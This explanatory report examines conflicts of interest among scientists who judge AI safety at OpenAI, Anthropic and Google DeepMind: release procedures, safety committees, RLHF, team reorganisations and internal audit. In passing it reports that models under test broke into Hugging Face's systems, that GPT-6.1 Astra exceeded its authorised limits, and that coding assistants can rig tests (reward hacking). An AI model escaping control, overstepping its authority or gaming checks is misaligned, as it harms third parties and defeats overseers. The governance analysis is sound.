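# Safety advice and commercial work: conflicts of interest among scientists at AI companies

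## Conflicts of interest and the roles scientists hold at AI companies

Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt the release of a new model. According to his website, he also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company, and is its chief technical adviser. Others rely on his judgement of safety, and holding both posts gives him a second interest in the industry he judges, though it does not prove that he has acted improperly.

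A conflict of interest is a situation in which a second interest, such as money, could distort a judgement that a person owes to others. At OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and Google DeepMind, it often takes the form of a dual role, in which the same person judges or advises on the safety of an AI system and also builds it, sells it or profits from it. The term is fairly new for such an old idea. Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, traced the first court case to use it in roughly its present sense to 1949, and *Black's Law Dictionary* had no entry for it until 1979.

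### Primary and secondary interests

Much of the theory of conflicts of interest comes from medicine, where doctors who test or prescribe drugs often have ties to the companies that sell them. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished primary interests, which follow from a professional's duties (a patient's health, the validity of research), from secondary interests such as financial gain. He considered most secondary interests legitimate, but saw a problem in conditions where they tend to unduly influence judgement about the primary interest.

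The US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies, adopted this distinction in 2009 with one change. Its *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a *risk* of undue influence, so nobody has to show that the particular person tends to be influenced. The committee counted professional advancement, recognition and favours to friends or students among the secondary interests. It considered money no more corrupting than ambition, and said that attention usually focuses on money because institutions can count it and write rules about it.

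Michael Davis and Andrew Stark (2001) instead based their definition on a relationship between two parties. A person has a conflict of interest if they must exercise judgement on another's behalf and have an interest that tends to make this judgement less reliable than it would normally be. "Interest" here covers any influence, loyalty, concern or emotion. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) adopts this definition.

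For AI companies, the useful part of this definition is the other party, to whom the judgement is owed. A doctor owes a judgement to the patient, while engineers and accountants, as Davis and Johnston point out, serve a client or an employer. If a safety researcher at an AI company owes a judgement only to the employer, owning the employer's shares hardly conflicts with that duty and may even strengthen it. The conflict is clear when other people rely on the same judgement, such as a nonprofit board, a regulator or members of the public who read the company's safety report.

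The legal scholar Rodwin, in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine*, would keep the term narrower. He argues that it has long had a settled meaning in law: someone has an obligation to serve a party or perform a role, and also has incentives or divided loyalties that encourage them to breach it. He blames Thompson and the Institute of Medicine for loosening this definition, because later writers included "intellectual" conflicts, so that every possible source of bias counts. In AI, a scientist who has argued for years that advanced AI could kill everyone brings strong convictions to a safety test. Davis and Stark's wide list of interests might include those convictions, but Rodwin's definition would exclude them unless some self-interest or divided loyalty came with them. His definition is more practical here, because a scientist can disclose or give up shares and posts, but doing either with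 a conviction is not very useful.

Bosten and Kleinberg treat every paper with at least one company-affiliated author as containing a conflict of interest, which they concede is a strict and literal reading. They examined 58,687 papers in natural language processing, the field from which today's chatbots grew. By this broad measure, 27.65 per cent of the papers contained a conflict, and more than a third of those from 2024 did. The figure measures how closely the field and the industry have grown together, but doesn't estimate how many results are skewed.

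### Conflict and bias

A conflict of interest comes from a person's position, while bias is a distortion of their judgement. A scientist with a large shareholding still has a conflict even if they assess a model completely fairly. Pride in the work may also badly bias a scientist who owns no shares. The National Academies' committee held that a conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest influences anyone. If money does distort a judgement, that is a different offence, such as malpractice or scientific misconduct, and has its own procedures. Lawyers routinely work with this distinction. Davis and Johnston report that all lawyers run into conflicts from time to time, and that the profession censures only those who take on the client without dealing with the conflict properly.

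According to The Embassy of Good Science's *Conflict of interest*, a guide to research ethics, a conflict of interest does not in itself breach research integrity, but a researcher who has one is more likely to act inappropriately, other things being equal.

People with conflicts of interest often reply that money would never sway them and that others should judge them by their decisions. The National Academies' committee rejected this argument on practical grounds. Research involves many small judgements, and outsiders can seldom work out the motives behind them. An inquiry thorough enough to try would invade people's privacy. People may also be influenced without knowing it. Judging the decisions themselves is no easier, because few of those affected have the expertise, and experts may reach a verdict only after the damage is done. The public may also not accept a sound decision if the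 person who made it stood to gain.

Paul Christiano, a researcher in alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend), joined OpenAI's safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This test is for companies rather than individuals, and it works wherever outsiders can check what a company does. But results are a poor guide to the gravest decisions, because evidence of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI would come too late for anyone to use. In the same statement, Christiano put the risk of such a loss at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three.

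### Institutions, duties and time

Organisations can have conflicts of interest too. The Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009) covers cases in which the finances of an institution or its senior officials put its main purposes at risk, for example when a university tests a drug on which it holds the patent, or a dean with a large stake in a device maker hands out laboratory space. Such conflicts are harder to police than individual ones. A superior with no stake can usually review a single researcher's conflict, but the standing of those who review their own institution's conflict may depend on its financial health. The committee therefore wanted the governing board to take charge. By then, only 38 per cent of the US academic medical centres that answered a survey had a policy on the institution's own financial interests.

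The parallel with AI companies holds only partly. A university can sell its shares in a drug company or ask another university's ethics board to review the trial. An AI company cannot give up its interest in its own product, so only outside review is available to it of these two remedies. Even a safety scientist who sold every share would still work for managers whose company wants to release the product.

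Two other situations resemble conflicts of interest but need different remedies. In a *conflict of obligation*, a person has two legitimate duties and neither takes priority, as when a doctor must keep a patient's infection secret and also protect the people the patient might infect. A research head whose company wants them both to advance capabilities and to keep the models safe is in much the same position, and selling shares would not help. In a *conflict of commitment*, outside posts, even respectable ones, may leave a person too little time and energy for their main one. This is a possible concern for any committee chair who, like Kolter, also runs a university department and holds posts at two companies, even if the posts were unrelated.

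### Safety frameworks, public benefit corporations and the main roles

An AI company's written policies partly determine whether its scientists owe their judgements to anyone beyond their employer. A safety framework is a company's written policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and its Responsible Scaling Officer is charged with carrying it out. A company can rewrite its own framework, so the scientists who apply it work under rules that their employer controls.

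A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI Group PBC, OpenAI's commercial arm. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit above OpenAI Group PBC, says that its own board's safety committee oversees practices across all of OpenAI. Because the legal form doesn't settle how much the public purpose should count against revenue, directors of a public benefit corporation face something close to a conflict of obligation.

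Seven roles recur in and around these companies. The entries describe typical arrangements, and individual contracts differ.

| Role | Who pays | What the person decides or advises on | Which interest pulls the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief scientist or research head | The company, usually in salary and shares | Which models to build; often also whether a model is ready | Success of the person's own research; value of the shares |
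| Head of safety | The company, usually in salary and shares | Which tests to run and what the results mean | The employer's launch plans; value of the shares; standing with colleagues |
| Officer for the safety framework | The company, usually in salary and shares | Whether a model and its safeguards meet the written policy | The employer's revenue; value of the shares |
| Board committee member | The company or its parent foundation, often alongside another employer | Whether a release may go ahead | Posts and stakes elsewhere in the industry; loyalty to fellow directors |
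| Member of an advisory council | The company, if anyone; a main employer elsewhere | Advice, without power to decide | Reappointment; access to the company; research funding |
| Adviser to a government | The government | Standards, tests and rules for the companies | Past, present or hoped-for posts in the industry; shares kept from earlier jobs |
| Outside assessor | Often the company under assessment; sometimes a government or a donor | Whether the company's safety claims hold up | The next contract; continued access to models |

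One person may hold several of these roles. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, he also became a non-voting observer on the board of the commercial arm. The Foundation's announcement described his work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, in the present tense. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) says he "served" there, while Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, calls him a current adviser to the government. The difference matters because past and present posts create different conflicts. Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

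The roles also differ in how much harm a conflict could do. The National Academies' committee proposed judging a conflict's severity by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is more valuable, the relationship is longer and closer, and the person has more discretion. The seriousness of the harm depends on what is at stake, how many people a decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. A research head with shares and a say over releases scores high on nearly every count. An advisory council member may take a fee from the same company but matter much less, because they have nothing to decide. Discretion matters particularly in AI because the tests leave so much room for it. Anthropic has told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to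 release, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Board committees and outside assessors could supply the independent review, but the National Academies' committee said that reviewers must have no conflicts of their own.

### Why a delayed release costs money

Frontier AI companies, the few that build the most capable general-purpose models, earn money by selling access to them through subscriptions and usage-based charges. Anthropic's prospectus of October 2026, the document a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, gives unusually detailed financial figures. Revenue depends largely on how much customers use the models, while many of the infrastructure costs are fixed, NDTV Profit reports. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic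 IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic has signed contracts since late 2025 to rent chips and servers for at least $417 billion. Anthropic owes this amount, almost 13 years of revenue at the first-half rate, regardless of how its business performs.

More than 80 per cent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and freely downloadable rivals trail the leading models by only about four months. On those figures, a model delayed two months for further safety tests could lose much of the period when it has the fewest substitutes. In a passage quoted by Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned investors that its precautions might slow its models' progress while rivals without such limits moved ahead. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also conceded that new models might come too fast for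 it to evaluate and safeguard them in time.

The financial pressure is easy to overstate. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the same prospectus as showing a profitable company with $131 billion on hand. He attributes the reported half-year loss of $80.7 billion to an accounting revaluation that followed the rise in Anthropic's share price. In his view, the company could comfortably survive a delay but would risk its growth and its place among rivals.

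Safety failures also cost money, and Anthropic lists damage to its brand and business among their possible effects, so commercial interest does not always favour an early release. But sales lost to a delay appear in the next quarter's accounts, while the harm from a hasty release may come much later or fall on people who never bought anything from the company. The pressure to release early also depends on what else a company sells. Anthropic takes substantially all of its revenue from AI tools, while Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, has income from advertising and cloud computing to help offset the effect of a late model.

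## Research leaders who judge the safety of what they build

Delaying a model can cost a company sales, so it matters who can delay one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish at least part of their release procedure. At all three, employees assess the evidence, and executives or management committees decide whether to release the model. The people who decide are therefore usually also responsible for the company's research or revenue.

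### Release decisions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that substantially advance the frontier, even if only staff will use them. The April 2025 version has two danger levels. A model at the High level could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, while a model at the Critical level could create risks with no ready precedent. OpenAI tracks these levels in biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself.

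Staff first run a set of automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI employees, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group makes a "holistic judgment" that considers the tests' reliability as well as their results, and it can ask for deeper research if it is unsure.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how the planned release could lead to severe harm, which safeguard blocks each route, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or propose stronger safeguards or different release conditions. OpenAI wants any further requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, so the reviewers must also consider the launch plans.

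At OpenAI, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether to release a model, accepts any remaining risk, and provides the staff and money for the safety work. Altman is also responsible for the company's revenue and fundraising. The company's leadership appoints the Advisory Group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". Only the board ranks above the chief executive. It can reverse decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review them and demand reports.

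Outsiders cannot easily tell how many members of the Advisory Group have a stake in the launches they review. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* pointed out that OpenAI had not published the members' names.

The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI makes these judgements itself, when the rival is already selling its model.

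OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that its unreleased model Astra might have reached this level in cybersecurity. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also linked the changes to an incident in July, when OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. It had therefore first judged its most dangerous model so far under rules it had expected to update beforehand.

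In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, use inside the company and public release. A safety review takes place between these stages. The Advisory Group may take part in the review, and the SSC oversees the process.

### Release decisions at Anthropic

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft and the comments. Together they make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for release or further development that depend on it.

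The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who elect some of the directors, normally learn of the decision after the two have made it. They have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that its models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already create. A second approval makes sense here because a company with careless rivals could use this argument to justify almost any release.

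Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, and publishes a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model in between. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant release decisions, but also proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it and receives staff reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic has somewhat limited this concentration of power in one person. Staff can take a complaint to someone else, including a director if it concerns the officer's own conduct, and the board receives an update on all complaints every quarter.

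Anthropic's public history of the policy (2026) includes a case of the company judging itself. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but Anthropic was both judging its own delay and relaxing a deadline it had missed. However, the public knows about the lapses only because Anthropic disclosed them.

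The judgements have since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". As an extra precaution, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Later that month it rewrote the whole policy. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI governance research institute GovAI notes that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In the current version, Anthropic separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

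### Release decisions at Google DeepMind

At Google DeepMind, committees make the decisions. According to Google (2026), a Launch Review forum approves the release of models, while the applications that Google builds with them go through separate reviews. An AGI Futures Council of senior managers from Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, complements these forums. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Alphabet's board has ultimate authority over the company.

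Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires staff to prepare a *safety case*, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, if a model reaches a critical capability level. A designated internal body must approve the safety case before a broad release, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms and policies. For misuse, the reviewers consider how well the safeguards work, how wide the release is and what other public models can already do. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and describes the aim as "balancing safety with innovation". The same reviewers therefore weigh both the danger and the value of going ahead. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

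Two other councils advise the company. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King chair the Responsibility and Safety Council, which checks research and projects against Google's AI principles. Ibrahim therefore helps run the organisation whose projects she reviews. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, leads the AGI Safety Council, which recommends safety measures.

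This management-led system can lead to cautious decisions. At the end of September 2026, Google released its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, only to vetted cybersecurity experts, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, announced the restriction himself and said that safe release at this level required a phased approach.

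Outsiders still have trouble judging how strict the internal standard is. Mowshowitz noted in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google said the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "satisfied required launch thresholds". This wording did not reassure him. He also found that Google's summary could not rule out that the model had reached several of the dangerous capability levels, and that many scores in its 217-page safety report lacked the context needed to interpret them.

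### Chief scientists with a safety role

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had more ways to influence its safety decisions than any chief scientist since. He led research at the company and sat on the board that supervised it. From July 2023 he and Jan Leike also led the Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control future AI systems much more capable than people. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other directors to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but three days later he signed a staff letter calling for Altman's return. He left OpenAI in May 2024.

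Sutskever's case suggests that builders do not always side with the product. He had a great deal to lose and still acted against the chief executive, Sam Altman. But the board accused Altman of a lack of candour and did not cite a dangerous model, so the episode is weak evidence of how Sutskever would have judged a release.

His successor as chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, soon joined a safety body too. In May 2024 OpenAI set up the first version of the SSC to advise the full board on critical safety decisions, and gave it 90 days to review the company's processes (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included Altman, Pachocki and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. OpenAI had just begun to train its next frontier model, so Pachocki was helping to review the safeguards for the research programme he led.

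Altman had left the committee by September 2024, when OpenAI named Kolter as its chair. By April 2025, Obsolete reported, Pachocki and the head of security, Matt Knight, were the only original staff members of the committee who still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. Those who had led preparedness, safety systems and alignment science had all left those roles. Pachocki has since warned publicly about the risks of AI.

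At Anthropic, one person has held both the top research post and the safety post. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer around the time of the October 2024 policy revision, the website AI Productivity reported. Kaplan is a physicist known for his work on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with more data and computing power. Few people are better able to understand what a new model might do. But as a researcher and founder, he also had an interest in the success of the models when he decided whether they met the policy. The July 2026 policy refers only to "a designated member of staff", so it is unclear from the policy whether he still holds the post. The policy also does not bar the head of research from holding it.

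Legg's dual role comes with less formal power. He is Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, and his council studies the dangers of the technology he works on. But the council makes recommendations, according to Google DeepMind (2025), and the Launch Review forum approves releases. By the National Academies committee's criteria, his conflict is less serious than that of a research head who signs off a model, because he has less discretion. But his advice protects the public only if the managers who make the decisions follow it.

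### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Some research is both safety work and product work, which makes it hard to give safety to one group of scientists and products to another. The best-known example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a way of training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. Christiano, Leike, Amodei, Legg and two colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017).

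The researchers wanted to train a system towards a goal that was hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of the system's behaviour and chose the better one. A second AI model, the *reward model*, learned from these choices to predict which behaviour people would prefer. The researchers then trained the system to behave in ways the reward model scored highly. They used about 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

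In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied RLHF to a language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. People preferred the answers of their model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched later that year, used a similar method. RLHF, which began as alignment research, turned a program that continued text into an assistant that millions of people wanted to use.

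Critics have argued that RLHF did more harm than good by speeding up the commercial race. Christiano defended his work on it in a 2023 essay, saying he did not find these arguments persuasive. Either way, an outsider in 2017 could not have told from the researchers' motives or their team's name whether the work would mainly serve safety or sales.

The overlap continues in today's models. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was applying its core alignment techniques at more stages of training for its most capable models. Its researchers are improving reward models to better detect unsafe behaviour, and are training models to be more honest about their actions and limits. They also want to reduce *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its trainers intended. Reward hacking is both an alignment problem and a product defect, as when a coding assistant rigs its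 tests to pass.

A rule that kept safety researchers away from commercial models would stop some of the most useful safety work. But the company also profits from this work, so not all of it should be counted as a sacrifice for safety. It is easier to have someone else judge the finished model. A researcher who improves a reward model does not also have to decide whether the model trained with it is safe enough to release.

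### The changes to OpenAI's safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised the teams that were supposed to look beyond the next product. When it founded the Superalignment team in 2023, it promised the team's work a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. In May 2024, less than a year later, it disbanded the team and moved some members to other groups, as Carrier Management (2024) reported. Leike, who had left days earlier, wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

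OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team in 2024 under Joshua Achiam to explain and promote the company's mission, that AGI should benefit all of humanity. It disbanded the small team in February 2026, called this part of the normal reorganisation of a fast-moving company, and made Achiam its chief futurist. He later left. Disbanding the team removed an internal advocate for the mission, but the team had no formal role in release decisions under the Preparedness Framework.

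The dispute over the Preparedness team bears more directly on releases. OpenAI announced the team in October 2023 to assess whether models posed catastrophic risks and design ways to contain those risks. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which followed that December, gave the team its formal role and set up the Safety Advisory Group, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Constantin's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject, and OpenAI had described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

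OpenAI denied this. A spokesperson told Constantin's publication, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The publication added the denial to its article and admitted that it should have asked for comment beforehand. It noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

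Both accounts describe specialists who each cover one kind of danger, so they differ less than the word "disbanded" suggests. Constantin objects that no single team now has the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. It is unclear what happened to the separate post of head of preparedness, which the spokesperson did not mention in the statement. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal duties, still listed this post beside the head of safety systems among those who could propose changes to the rules.

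Several senior people left around the same time, including Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. A departure alone doesn't show that a person lost an argument about safety, but each one leaves the company with less experience, and a newcomer may find it harder to stand up to executives who have been there for years.

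### Integrated and separate safety teams

Supporters of integrated teams want safety researchers to work alongside the people who train the models so that the researchers can find problems earlier. The attack on Hugging Face supports this argument, because the models escaped during an internal test, and a reviewer who first examined them shortly before release would have been too late.

OpenAI's response to the attack also depends on close cooperation. Its new monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams at once when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it covers. Earlier monitoring focused on the work OpenAI considered riskiest and missed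 some training runs in which models used tools. Someone who knows the training runs well is more likely to notice such a gap.

The argument for separating safety researchers from product teams is that someone must be able to refuse a launch. A safety researcher on a product team may report to a manager whose success depends on the launch. The researcher may also have helped build the safeguards, and would then be judging their own work. Even without pressure, colleagues who have spent months solving a model's problems together may come to see the remaining ones as acceptable. A separate reviewer has less reason to accept a model's flaws.

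But a separate team can be just as weak. The Superalignment team had its own leaders and a public promise of computing power, and it lasted less than a year. If the chief executive appoints a team's head, sets its budget and can dissolve it, the team is independent only as long as the chief executive wants it to be. Whether reviewers work in a separate team therefore matters less than who appoints them, who can remove them and who has to listen to their refusal. A company could also use both arrangements, with integrated researchers to find problems and a separate group to decide whether the problems are solved.

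### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI discussed the decision in its November account of how it manages risk.

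This is strong evidence that a company's own safety organisation can overrule a planned launch. It happened about two months after the disputed change to the Preparedness team, so it counts against critics' fear that the new structure would leave nobody able to stop a release.

The decision does not prove that Jain, or any other head of safety, could stop a launch against the chief executive's wishes. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate makes the final decision, so a cancellation needs their consent. A case where the head of safety blocked a launch that the chief executive wanted would be stronger evidence.

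The commercial sacrifice is also uncertain. Business customers do not want an AI agent that exceeds its authority, so the safety problem was also a product problem. AFP reported that OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, so it still had a new flagship to sell. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had to expect intense criticism if another model got out of control. OpenAI's response to a danger that paying customers would never notice, found when it had nothing else to sell and little outside attention, would be better evidence of the strength of its safety staff.

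### Internal audit and the three lines of defence

Other industries have long tried to let specialists work closely with a business while someone independent checks the result. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, proposed in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies adopt a model common in banking and other fields. Research and product teams form the first line, because they create the risks and must manage them every day. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, setting standards, advising these teams and challenging their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, examine whether the other two do their jobs, and they report to the board.

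Schuett argued for the auditors in more detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). They are employees, so they can see far more than most outsiders, but they are organisationally independent of senior management. They could check whether the reviewers received all the test results, or whether the company's monitoring covered every training run it was supposed to cover, without needing to decide whether a particular model is safe. Schuett expected them to find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and offer whistleblowers someone to turn to.

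He also warned that audits slow work down and are only as good as the auditors' ability to recognise bad practice, which is difficult in a field with few settled methods. He added that senior managers may gain influence over the auditors. At an AI company, this danger is greater if the auditors own shares, because they then profit from launches that their findings could delay.

The companies have adopted parts of the idea. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it carries out its policy, but does not specify who conducts them or require that person to be independent of the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. About once a year, it also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were right. OpenAI has a chief compliance officer and describes continuing legal and compliance reviews, which resemble Schuett's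 second line. Its published description of who is responsible for risk does not mention an internal auditor.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also asks companies to assign separate responsibility for managing risks, for supporting and monitoring this work, and for assuring the board that it is adequate. OpenAI's governance framework is meant to satisfy the code. Google's AGI Futures Council brings Alphabet's directors into the discussion, but they sit with the senior managers whose decisions an auditor would have to examine.

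## Safety committees, trusts and outside advisers

An internal auditor reports to the board, so an audit protects the public only if the directors can act on it. At OpenAI, a committee of directors can halt a release. Anthropic lets outside trustees choose most of its directors. OpenAI also consults outside experts who can only advise. Some people in these posts also work or hold investments elsewhere in the AI industry.

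### How OpenAI's safety committee separated from management

OpenAI put its board chairman, Bret Taylor, in charge of the first SSC in May 2024. The directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman joined him, but the other six members, including Altman and Pachocki, worked for the company. The committee only advised the full board, so Altman could help write its safety advice and then, as a director, help decide whether to follow it.

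IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* reported a complaint by the news site TechCrunch that the committee was full of company insiders. OpenAI had promised to consult outside experts but named only two, the cybersecurity specialist Rob Joyce and the former Justice Department official John Carlin, and had not explained how much influence they would have. OpenAI did not immediately reply to IT Brew.

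After its 90-day review, the committee recommended that it become independent. In September 2024 OpenAI turned it into an "independent Board oversight committee" that could delay launches, Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board that can stop its model releases*. Altman and the other employees left the committee. Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. The committee was independent only of management, since all four members were still OpenAI directors.

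The committee gained legal weight in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit based in California, and both states' attorneys general supervise charities. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The two attorneys general agreed not to oppose the revised plan in return for commitments, several of which concern the committee.

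Kolter said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But those powers had rested on a resolution of OpenAI's own board. Under its agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI must notify the state before it materially changes the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

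### What the committee can stop

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require the company to add safeguards or halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's standards for release. This matters because OpenAI's managers write and interpret those standards, which are set out in the Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI also promised the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the company and the nonprofit. On these questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, called this rule and the power to halt releases "silver linings", according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*.

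The rule goes further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who weigh profit against the public purpose. It gives a court or an attorney general a standard to enforce. But it can't ensure that directors ignore money, and the National Academies' committee warned that people may not notice when an interest influences them.

The SSC's powers before a release are less clear. The California agreement lets it oversee model development as well as deployment, but expressly mentions halting only releases. The approval right may also cover a dangerous training run or internal test, depending on how the contract defines "safety and security". OpenAI had not published that wording by early September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that has criticised the restructuring. The July attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test, so a committee that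 could only stop releases would have had no power to prevent it.

The nonprofit's control also depends on a special class of shares that lets it appoint OpenAI Group's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can give up these shares. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that these rights and the SSC's contract will remain in force after the planned stock market listing.

### How the committee has used its powers

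When OpenAI completed the restructuring, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". He told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. A few days later, O'Brien asked Kolter whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes to one. Kolter declined to answer because the committee's proceedings were confidential.

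In May 2026, Kolter testified in the lawsuit that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against the company and Altman. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for more data had held up releases "many other times". He reported no resistance from the company.

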